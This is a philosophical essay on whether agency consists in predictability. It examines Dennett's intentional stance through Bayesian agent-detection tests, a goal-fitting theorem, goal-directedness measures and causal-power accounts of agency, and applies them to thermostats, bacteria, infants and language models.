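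A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("if the room is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the room close to the set temperature"). The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas describing it as an agent that wants to win takes only a few words.

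The same reasoning applies to Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. The table is enormously long, while the description "it talks as Aunt Bertha would" is short. A test that scores short descriptions higher would therefore favour treating the machine as an agent. We would expect this result from a formal version of Dennett's view, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Block was right.

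Orseau and colleagues start by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Let M_g be the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to what the system did, and let M_d be the same for the device descriptions. The two halves cancel, and Bayes' rule becomes:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this out on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description takes one balloon as the goal. At every step, the system makes a best move towards it with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε beforehand, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, exactly one of the four moves is best at each step. If the system makes the best move k times in T steps, the probability of its path, given goal u, is:

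π_u = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T, and 1/3 appears because there are three wrong moves to choose from. M_g is the average of π_u over the four balloons.

The device rules depend only on what is in the cell directly ahead and on the system's last move. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different rules. Devices can make errors too, so the formula averages over all the ways in which the four moves could be distributed in each situation:

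M_d = the product, over all situations, of 3! × (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄!) / (n + 3)!

The numbers n₁ to n₄ count how often the system made each move in that situation, and n is their total.

The table gives the results for six paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of M_d or M_g, so a lower score is better. A gap of 2.3 means one kind of description made the path ten times as probable as the other.

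| What the system did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
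| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these results match what people would probably say. The test even counts a system as an agent when it takes a clumsy route, as long as the balloon is hard to reach by accident. But three of the results show how much the test's verdicts depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed.

For the system that changed direction halfway, the result depends on whether the agent description allows goals to change. If the goal must stay the same throughout, the agent score is 92.1, much worse than the device score of 64.5, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If the goal can change, the odds are about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

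The system that turned at walls looks as if it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues observe that it seems to lose its agency once we notice the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls was not among the four goals on their list, so their test did not consider a description of the system as an agent with that goal.

For the random system, the test gives a 92% probability that it is a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description. The test compares only the agent and device descriptions, so the more probable one may still predict poorly. Dennett's requirement that an intentional system be reliably predictable is a separate condition.

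### Ten steps in a straight line

A made-up example, not taken from Orseau and colleagues' experiments, shows how the formulas work. A system moves straight ahead for ten steps across empty cells. One of the four balloons is further along the same line, and the other three are behind the system.

For the balloon ahead, every move is the best one, so π_u = 1/11. For each of the others, every move is wrong, so π_u = (1/3)^10 / 11, which is small enough to ignore. Averaging over the four balloons gives:

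M_g ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

The system is in the same situation at every step, with an empty cell ahead and a last move in the same direction. It makes the same move all ten times, so:

M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6/1716

The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035), or 87%.

The device description predicts worse because almost everything in it has to be estimated from the path. It gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, and the product of these is 6/1716. If we already know which balloon is the goal, the agent description gives the moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. We know from the start which move would be right, and have to estimate only how often the system makes it.

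Now suppose that another observer knows many machines that never turn. She gives this rule a quarter of the probability she assigns to devices and leaves the rest as before. The rule predicts all ten moves with certainty, so:

M_d = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 6/1716 ≈ 0.253

The probability that the system is an agent is now about 8%. The system has done the same thing, and both observers have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

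Watching the system keep going straight would drive the two observers further apart. After twenty steps in a straight line, the first is about 95% sure that the system is an agent, while the second thinks this less than 5% likely. They could bring their views together by putting a wall in front of the balloon to see what the system does.

A defender might object that the second observer favours a perfect device without also favouring a perfect agent. If she gives a quarter of the probability she assigns to agents to ones that never make mistakes, divided equally among the four goals, the probability of an agent rises to 24%. This correction is reasonable, but the system's behaviour doesn't require it.

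Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and accept that the probability reflects an observer's biases and background knowledge. This makes sense if the test measures evidence. Someone who has taken many toy cars apart should be slower than other people to attribute a goal to something that rolls across a floor. The relativity is harder to reconcile with the constitution claim, that being an agent just is being predictable as one. Dennett rejected that kind of relativity, so he would need to say which prior is right.

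One candidate is a prior over every rule a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter programs. A program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a program can contain a general recipe for pursuing goals. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding that recipe, which lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits. The agent description's advantage therefore never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the observer watches.

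Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises slow programs. This creates the opposite problem. Everything may look like an agent if devices are penalised for computation time but agents are not penalised for working out their best moves. They suggest compensating by penalising the length of a goal twice as heavily. That may be a sensible adjustment, but someone has to decide how large a penalty is fair.

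### A goal for every machine

When there are only four balloons to choose from, many kinds of behaviour look aimless. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what happens if an observer can attribute any goal to a system, along with any beliefs about its surroundings. They assume the observer knows the system's policy, a full account of how it would respond to any series of inputs. This is far more than anyone could learn by watching the system.

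The observer imagines an environment in which an event called success may happen at each step. A policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, she can say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, since beliefs can be false.

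McGregor and colleagues show that things other than agents can also be uniquely suited to a goal in this way. They prove that a policy is the only optimal policy for some environment with a goal if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

The same researchers prove the theorem in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one. Suppose that at some point a system tosses a coin to decide between left and right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities it would have if it always went left there and if it always went right. At least one of these must be as high as the average, so another policy does at least as well.

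For the other half of the theorem, they construct an environment to fit any deterministic policy. As long as the system does exactly what that policy requires, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step. If it ever does anything else, it can no longer succeed.

Suppose a traffic light that could show red, amber or green is stuck on red, whatever its sensors detect. In the environment that fits its policy, it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it stays red. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)^n, which shrinks towards zero, so the light is certain to succeed eventually. A light that turned green at the third step would have only three chances to succeed, and would fail with probability 1/64. Staying red is therefore the only optimal policy. The broken light behaves just as a perfectly rational agent would if it believed that showing any other colour would end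 its chances of success.

Requiring that an agent's beliefs change rationally with experience does not help, because even the broken traffic light can have beliefs that do. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, the rest of the policy remains optimal for an updated version of that environment after each step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it always assumes the system has not yet succeeded, because only the first success counts and the system's choices after it make no difference.

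McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and present it as a challenge for tests like Orseau's. If every deterministic system perfectly pursues some goal, then perfect pursuit of a goal cannot distinguish agents from other things, such as a stuck traffic light or Dennett's lectern.

The theorem does not refute Dennett, because he never said that fitting some goal was enough. We can write down the traffic light's goal only if we already know that it always shows red. The story about ruin is also longer than "it is stuck on red" and predicts nothing more. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They also acknowledge that the framework provides no way to tell which of the possible beliefs and goals are better to attribute.

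The ten steps in a straight line show how a Bayesian test can avoid the problem. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten moves. Suppose an observer treats making each exact sequence as a separate goal and considers all these goals equally likely. One of them fits the system's behaviour perfectly, but it gets less than a millionth of the prior probability. Taken together, the goals predict no better than rolling a four-sided die. Agent descriptions become useful for prediction only when the observer favours some goals over others, so their predictive success depends largely on the choice of goals.

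The theorem also has an exception. Suppose a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He can only choose a probability p of driving on, which is the same at each exit. To succeed, he must drive on once and then turn off, which has a probability of p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, so the only optimal policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which works a quarter of the time.

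McGregor and colleagues suspect limits of this kind may help explain why some attributions are better than others. If we know the driver has no memory, we can understand why he tosses a coin. But a limit on memory is a fact about his internal workings, even if an observer can sometimes infer it from his behaviour.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

An 87% probability that a system is an agent describes an observer's confidence, not the degree to which the system is an agent. We might also want to know how strongly the system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this based on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

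In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. They first model a mouse that wants the cheese but may be more or less good at getting it. Its probability of making a given move is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the expected value of that move and β measures how rational the mouse is. If β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes more and more certain to choose the cheese. They then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse and calculate:

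MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the move made) − ln(1/number of possible moves)

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The second is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two moves. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β can be negative and its failures are clearly not accidental.

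MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small simulated grid, where a system had to cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff while gusts of wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The more often the system moved at random, the closer its score came to zero. In a second experiment, they made the goal easier by adding more target squares. The best policy's score for reaching any of these squares fell, since more policies could now do well by luck. But when they looked for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the system was heading for the nearest target squares and the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its behaviour better.

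This measure avoids the traffic-light problem only if someone chooses in advance what the goal could be about. Suppose a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese does not help us predict what it does. Its score is zero, which seems correct. But if we ask whether it wants to end up on the right-hand side, the same mouse scores 0.69, as high as the mouse that always finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be about the system's own actions. They therefore say it would not be very informative to measure how strongly a language model pursues the goal of producing the text it writes.

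MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the goal only over the effects of the system's actions, not the actions themselves. They also mention penalising complicated goals. Both options are sensible, but someone still has to decide which effects to measure. If a system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore regard the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

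The score also compares the goal only with random behaviour, not with rival device descriptions. A thermostat that always switches the heating on and off at the right times would get the highest possible score for keeping a room warm. Orseau and colleagues' test would put it on the borderline, since a simple rule predicts its behaviour just as well. A graded measure can show how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, but someone who uses it to define agency would still have to explain why the thermostat is not an agent.

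Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good because none can get the mouse any cheese, so its goal-directedness score is zero whether it is searching or wandering about. They think this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to say that the maze provides no evidence either way, but the example shows that a mouse can want cheese without the measure detecting it.

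Their stronger objection is that goals described with different degrees of precision can predict the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that fills its stomach, and it may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. All of these goals predict the same run. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the mouse's choices can affect whether it eats only through where it stands, its score for standing in the right place must be at least as high as its score for eating. So the score alone can never show that the mouse goes to that place in order to eat.

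Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse's score is still a matter of fact once we have chosen the goal, the possible moves and the environment. But different choices give different scores, and anyone defending the constitution claim needs a reason to prefer one of them.

Even after we make these choices, almost identical systems can get very different scores. Two policies might differ only in their first move, which takes one system into a part of the grid where it has many chances to show its goal and the other into a part where it has hardly any. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and checking which goals still predict a system's behaviour might separate its true goals from those that happened to fit.

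## What agency consists in if it is a causal power

A mouse running to some cheese scores well on most measures of goal-directedness, and so would Block's robot going to the fridge. Objectors think the mouse has something that the robot lacks. In step 4 of their argument, they claim that being an agent consists at least partly in having certain causal powers, but they do not specify which ones. Until someone specifies them, a defender of Dennett can fairly ask what his account is supposed to have left out. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed answers, but they agree on very little beyond the claim that predictability is not enough.

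### The cockerel and the metal strip

When a cockerel crosses a farmyard to get out of the sun, instinct may dictate that it looks for shade, but we naturally assume that the cockerel itself decides exactly which way to walk. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) builds an account of agency on this assumption. In her terms, the cockerel settles what its body does. Some details of its route remain open until about the time it moves, and the cockerel then fixes them.

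The metal strip in an old thermostat has a different kind of power, because it has to bend whenever it warms up. The cockerel could cross the yard or stay put in the same circumstances. Philosophers call the cockerel's power a two-way power, because its owner can either exercise it or refrain. Steward later defended her view under that name in *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020).

Her 2009 paper gives four conditions. An agent:

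1. can move all or part of something we think of as its body;
2. has some kind of subjective point of view;
3. has at least simple mental states, such as wanting, trying and perceiving;
4. settles some of its body's movements, so that nothing made those movements necessary beforehand, and they come first from the agent and only secondarily from triggers around it.

Beliefs are not on the list. Steward thinks a cockerel can want shade or see a dog without having anything as elaborate as a belief, and that this is enough for it to be an agent. Her account is therefore less demanding than Dennett's in one way, but much more demanding in another, because Dennett's intentional systems need no subjective point of view and can exist in a world where the past fixes everything.

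She supports her view with a 1995 experiment by Spelke, Phillips and Woodward. Seven-month-old babies watched a video in which one object moved towards another and either touched it or stopped short, and then the second object moved. The babies looked longer when there had been no contact, as if they expected an object to stay still until something pushed it. They showed no such surprise when people made the same movements. This suggests that starting one's own movements is part of our concept of an agent from very early on, and that objectors did not add it later to defeat Dennett. It does not prove that anything in the world fits the concept.

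Steward accepts that first impressions can mislead us. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, may look as if it is choosing its way. She argues that once we find that a few simple equations govern its movement, we have no reason to think an agent is directing it. This sounds sensible, but Orseau and colleagues' test would give a similar result, since a short device description predicts the paramecium well. Steward can answer that the equations are only evidence that the paramecium lacks the power to settle anything. She then needs a way to recognise this power in creatures whose equations nobody has found. Her paper relies mostly on how animals strike people who watch them, and she admits that this impression may weaken simply because a creature looks less like us.

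### Swimming cells

The philosopher Tyler Burge reached the opposite verdict on the paramecium in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). In his view, agency begins long before minds do. A creature exercises primitive agency when its behaviour is coordinated, serves a function and comes from the whole organism rather than from one subsystem. A paramecium does this when it swims by beating its cilia, even if it cannot perceive or want anything. Digestion doesn't count as primitive agency because the gut does it without the rest of the animal.

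Burge's condition concerns how a movement comes about, so an observer cannot tell whether it is met just from how well the movement suits a goal. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, a circuit through the spinal cord makes the leg kick. The kick would suit someone who wanted to push the doctor away, but the patient as a whole did not do it. The condition is harder to apply to a jellyfish, which has no brain, or to a single cell, where it is unclear what distinguishes the whole creature from its subsystems.

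Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), are more specific about what makes something a whole. They begin with a description few people would dispute, that an agent does something by itself in an environment according to some goal or norm. They then ask what must be true of a system for each part of this description to hold.

First, an agent must be a system whose boundary does not depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together. Even a clock, whose parts are connected, counts as one thing because people want to know the time. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, we would need a second observer to draw the first one's boundary, and so on for ever. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Barandiaran and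 colleagues call this condition individuality.

Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. They think an agent as a whole has to regulate its exchange with its surroundings from within. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane does this, while a cell that bursts because water has seeped in does not. The pumping cell spends energy, but an agent need not supply the energy itself. A gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, and steers with tiny movements of its wings. Asymmetry could also be measured through statistical patterns, such as changes inside the bird that regularly come before changes in its path. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that such measures depend on assumptions that complex systems may violate, for instance that the statistics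 stay the same over time.

The third condition, normativity, requires that the activity can go well or badly by the system's own standard. A bacterium's swimming goes well if it leads to sugar, which helps keep the bacterium alive, and badly if it leads to poison. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts inside the patient's body but doesn't meet this condition, because the patient isn't regulating it to achieve anything. Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions and define agency as an organisation that regulates its own exchange with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

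This definition is meant to explain why a mouse needs food and a barometer needs nothing. Dennett's method takes such needs for granted and uses them to work out what the mouse ought to want. Dennett explained the needs themselves by evolution, while Barandiaran and colleagues explain them by the mouse's present organisation, which falls apart without food. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) goes further and argues that self-maintaining systems give rise to a form of causation peculiar to agents, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

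Not everyone agrees that this gets rid of the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) splits normativity into two conditions, one about goals and one about adapting, and argues that whether a system meets any of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice of reference frame. The argument seems least convincing for individuality, since a cell's membrane keeps its contents in regardless of where a biologist draws the line. It is more convincing for goals, because a bacterium's behaviour might serve its own survival or that of its colony. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that self-stabilisation cannot be sufficient for agency, and that accounts based on it count too many systems as agents. A candle flame, for example, draws in the air it needs and returns to its shape after a draught. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it because it doesn't adjust its behaviour when it is about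 to go out, but this exclusion depends heavily on what "regulate" means.

### Four levels and two laws

Ohmura and colleagues start from the same three conditions but focus on how an act begins. An arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier activity in the brain. No point in this chain looks like the start of the act, and they think none will as long as we look at a single level.

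A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate their four levels of agency. If it keeps going until the floor is clean, it has reached the first level, goal-directedness. If it also breaks off to recharge when its battery runs low, it has reached the second, switching between goals. It would reach the third by generating a goal that nobody gave it, such as sorting the toys it finds under the sofa. To reach the fourth, agent-determinism, it would need laws of its own in addition to those that govern its parts. They say that philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually have this last level in mind, while most people who study the intentional stance start at the first level and try to work up to the higher ones.

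Their two-level model is meant to show that the fourth level is physically possible. Leaving out influences from outside, it has two rules:

c(T + 1) = P(c(T))

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), e(t))

Here c is the coded list that gives the system an equation to satisfy, P is the law by which the list changes, and x is the physical state that determines what the networks X and Y do. The second rule changes x to reduce the error e, which depends on both c and x.

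Simple arithmetic can stand in for the networks. Suppose X multiplies a number by x, Y adds y to it, and at first x = 2 and y = 3. The list requires that XY = YX, meaning that the order makes no difference. Starting from 1, adding first gives (1 + 3) × 2 = 8, while multiplying first gives 1 × 2 + 3 = 5, so the error is 3. The system lowers y until it reaches 0, where both orders give 2, and comes to rest. Then the list changes to require that XX = X, meaning that multiplying twice gives the same result as multiplying once. Starting from 1, multiplying twice gives 4 and multiplying once gives 2, so the system lowers x until it reaches 1. The system started moving again because its own list changed, which is how Ohmura and colleagues explain the beginning of an act. They add that a system could switch off the feedback, as they think happens in sleep, and then changes to the list would produce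 no movement.

In the model, the list does not depend on x. But the list must be stored in some physical part of the system, so its independence from x shows only that one part of the system can change without another, as in most machines.

Suppose a heating system serves three rooms. By day, it adjusts the valves until the kitchen and the study are equally warm. At ten in the evening, a clock changes the instruction, and the system makes the study and the bedroom equally warm instead. The temperature of each room depends entirely on its molecules, just as X and Y depend on x. The instruction is a short list of rooms to compare, and it changes according to a law that doesn't depend on the temperatures. This system seems to have everything the two rules require, yet nobody would say that the clock is an "I" that initiates actions. Requiring the list to respond to experience wouldn't help much,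 since the clock could learn when the family goes to bed.

So the model shows how one physical part of a system could set goals for another, which may be a good account of goal-switching, but it does not establish that an agent level acts on the physical level. Ohmura and colleagues also say that the model satisfies the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. But one of those conditions, individuality, concerns how a system creates its own boundary, a question they set aside. They concede that it is not yet clear how meaningful goals could arise inside the system.

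### Using the intentional stance as evidence

Steward and Barandiaran and colleagues replace Dennett's test. The philosopher Christian List keeps it, but accepts only the evidence claim and rejects the constitution claim. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) compares the test to a driving licence, which is a good indication that someone can drive but isn't what being able to drive consists in. Similarly, if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise.

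He gives three conditions for free will: the system acts on beliefs and desires, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and its mental states control what it does. But he argues that the first condition implies the second. When political scientists explain someone's vote by her preferences, they assume she could have voted for another party. This kind of explanation would make no sense if she had no options.

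Unlike Steward, List thinks that such options could exist even if physics fixed everything that happens. Suppose a man's brain can be in either of two physical states when he is thirsty and looking at a menu. One always leads him to order tea, and the other coffee. Only one order is possible given the exact state of his brain, but both are possible given only that he is thirsty and looking at the menu. List holds that the second kind of possibility is the one relevant to choice, because it belongs to the level at which we describe people as agents.

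However, things that are not agents also have possibilities of this kind. If we know only that a roulette wheel is spinning, the ball may land on red or black, even if its exact speed already determines which. List would say that we have no reason to describe the wheel as an agent. That is a fair reply, but it means that his condition about alternatives can do little to distinguish agents from other things. We would have to distinguish them almost entirely by asking whether describing something as an agent gives the best explanation, which is very close to Dennett's original position.

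### Five cases

The differences between these accounts are easier to see if we apply them to the same five things: a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a six-month-old baby reaching for a rattle, an adult human, and a language model that can use tools to run programs and edit files. Not every author discusses every case, so some of the verdicts are our extensions of their views.

| | Dennett | Steward | Burge | Barandiaran and colleagues | Ohmura and colleagues | List |
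|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Bottom of the scale | No | No | No | Level 1 | No |
| Bacterium | Low on the scale | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Level 1 | Probably not |
| Baby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Level 3 or 4 | Probably |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Level 4 | Yes |
| Language model with tools | Yes, if predictable enough | Probably not | No | No | Level 1 or 2 | Possibly |

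List, Dennett, and Barandiaran and colleagues all attribute little or no agency to the thermostat, but for different reasons. List thinks we don't need to treat it as an agent because we have a simpler explanation of its behaviour. Dennett thought it would rank higher on his scale if we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, these additions would not make it an agent as long as the householder still decided what temperature was right and the device did nothing to maintain itself.

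Dennett's critics disagree about whether bacteria are agents. Some bacteria swim in a straight line for a while, then tumble and set off in a random new direction. They tumble less often when the concentration of sugar is rising, so they gradually drift towards the sugar. Steward takes the simplicity of this rule as a reason to deny that the bacterium settles anything. Barandiaran and colleagues do not see its simplicity as a problem, because following the rule helps to sustain the bacterium. As *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) observes, their criterion requires no mental states or representations, so bacteria qualify.

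The baby raises a small difficulty for any account based on self-maintenance, because she would not survive a week without her parents. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that every agent depends on a web of relations with others and with its surroundings, but they require the agent to contribute to keeping itself going. The baby does this by breathing, sucking, and crying when she is hungry. It is much harder to say whether she has reached the fourth level in Ohmura and colleagues' account, because they don't know how to carry out the relevant intervention on a real brain.

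On Dennett's account, a language model that is repairing a program is a far better candidate for agency than a bacterium. It runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes the code and tries again, and we can predict much of this by assuming that it wants the tests to pass. But Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a language model as a library that talks and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent, even with the extensions that engineers use to make it behave like one. Such a model does not produce or maintain itself, it has no norms of its own, and it is only partly the source of its interaction with the world, since it waits for a prompt.

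The reason about waiting for a prompt seems the weakest of these. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, and imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The point about norms is stronger. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a limited sort of agent. But they note that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and plans. They do not think this excludes such systems from agency, but it distinguishes them from animals, which also form and change their final goals.

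### Does naming a power explain anything?

In a play by Molière, a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which only repeats what he was asked to explain. Someone might make the same complaint about step 4. If we ask why the cockerel is an agent, Steward's answer that it has the power to settle its own movements may seem to tell us nothing new.

The student's answer tells us that the cause lies in the opium and not in the patient's boredom, but it explains little until a chemist finds out what in the opium has this effect. Similarly, we can explain the thermostat strip's power to bend only because we know about its two metals. The complaint is therefore a bigger problem for Steward's account than for that of Barandiaran and colleagues. They describe the kind of organisation that gives a system its power, and a biologist can check whether a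 cell is organised this way. Steward tells us what the power allows an animal to do, but very little about how.

She might reply that the agent is the source of its movements and that nothing more basic explains this. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, shows why this reply is tempting. She imagines a complex computer with states that resemble beliefs and desires. In a certain informational state, it has an 80% chance of suppressing one of its desires and a 20% chance of acting on it. Neither its designer nor its surroundings determine which it does, yet the computer does not seem to control what it does and looks more like a place where causes operate than a source of action.

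But human beings may be no different. If we describe a woman's decision as a series of events in which beliefs and desires cause a movement, the description seems to leave her out too. Philosophers who favour such descriptions answer that the beliefs and desires are hers, and that they guide the movement as it unfolds. Others think we need a different kind of cause, and some of them appeal to two-way powers. O'Brien does not settle this dispute. Until it is settled, objectors can say that a prediction-based account omits control, but they cannot claim to have explained control themselves.

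### What is left for the agent to do?

If nerve cells and muscles already account for every movement of a woman's arm, her intention may seem to have no work left to do. List has a good answer to this worry. He says that an intention causes an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens, which requires two things to be true:

1. Without the intention, the person would not have acted.
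2. With the intention, she would also have acted in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose a woman raises her arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote "yes", she would have kept it down. With the intention, she would have raised it even if a few of her nerve cells had fired a little differently. Raising her arm therefore depended on the intention but not on the exact state of her brain. This makes the intention a better candidate for what made the difference, even though it is nothing over and above what her brain was doing.

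This allows mental states to be causes, but it may also allow more of them than objectors would like. We could say that Block's robot "wants milk" whenever it is at any of the places in its table from which it goes to the fridge. If the robot had not been at one of these places, it would have stayed where it was, and if it had been at a different one of them, it would still have gone. Wanting milk, in this sense, seems to pass both tests. The table is also far too large for anyone to predict the robot's behaviour without talking of wants and beliefs. List could insist that the evidence misleads us about the robot, but it is hard to see which of his conditions the robot fails.

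Steward's account has a different problem, because she requires that nothing necessitate an agent's movements. Briegel and Müller (2015) present this problem as a dilemma in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*. Suppose a cat knocks a book off a table. If the state of the world thousands of years ago made this inevitable, it is hard to see how the fall could be up to the cat. Now suppose it was not inevitable, and imagine rewinding the world to the moment before and replaying it a hundred times. The book falls in about seventy of the replays, and the cat leaves it alone in the rest. Everything about the cat beforehand was the same each time, so the difference looks like pure chance, and what happens by chance is not up to the cat either.

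Briegel and Müller reply with a model called projective simulation. A system stores fragments of its past experience in a network, and when something happens, it moves at random from one fragment to another until it reaches one that triggers an action. Rewards strengthen some of the connections, so the probabilities come to reflect the system's own history. They argue that we can then attribute even a random outcome to the system. This is a good answer to the claim that chance always undermines control, because a random walk through one's own memories is very different from a random twitch. But it doesn't explain why the cat settles the matter differently in two replays that begin in the same way. An ordinary computer could also run the model with numbers that merely look random and behave just as sensibly, so it is doubtful that agency requires chance, even though a system can make good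 use of it.

If Steward is right that the fourth condition is necessary for agency, we would have to find out whether the world is deterministic before we could say whether anyone has ever done anything. She accepts that her paper leaves open whether even human beings are agents in her sense. Someone who is more certain that people act than of any theory in physics will take this as a reason to drop the fourth condition or, like List, to weaken it.

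### Only the organisms we know?

Another worry is that these conditions just list features of animals and so exclude everything else. Block's charge of chauvinism about Martians would then apply to any account of agency that requires cells and membranes.

Steward suspects that agency will turn out to be biological, but insists that nothing in the concept rules out an artificial agent. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the chemistry of cells out of their definition so that it is not limited to living things. An AI system that earned the money for its own electricity and repairs, and changed its plans when funds ran low, would at least come closer to meeting this definition than a chatbot does.

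Yet it is not clear why self-maintenance should matter so much. A woman whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed could be kept alive by machines and still choose a film and press a button to play it. Her choice does nothing to sustain her, and she contributes very little to her own survival, but she is as much an agent as her nurse. Barandiaran and colleagues could point out that some of her cells still maintain themselves, but those cells do not make pressing the button her action. Self-maintenance may explain how agents came to exist, and why anything matters to them, without being what their agency consists in.

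### What prediction-based accounts get right

The critics discussed so far argue that Dennett's account omits something, but Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that the critics have left something out too.

Many who treat agency as a causal power say that an agent must really have internal representations of its goals and of how to reach them, not just behave as if it did. But a system could have such representations and still make no progress towards its goals. Suppose a coding assistant represents two goals, to keep a program short and to make it easy to read. It deletes all the explanatory comments, then writes them back, and keeps repeating this. Each step serves a goal that it really represents, and it calculates each step perfectly, but it still lacks something important to agency.

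Dennett's account has to take this into account, because an observer can work out a system's goals from its behaviour only if the behaviour is coherent. Nobody could predict the assistant well by treating it as a single rational agent. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of his paper, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing these goals, or each action will undo what the last one achieved. Shea therefore proposes that accounts based on real representations should add mechanisms for coherence to their list of what makes a system an agent. Systems with more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals need these mechanisms more, because they have more ways to undermine their own goals.

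Human beings are often incoherent, but Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, so his proposal does not rule out people who act incoherently, for example by buying running shoes and never running. Objectors can also use his proposal to state their position better. Unity of purpose shows up in behaviour, which is why we can detect it by taking the intentional stance, but something in the agent has to produce it. Nothing in Block's robot weighs one goal against another. The robot behaves coherently because its programmers were coherent when they filled in its table.

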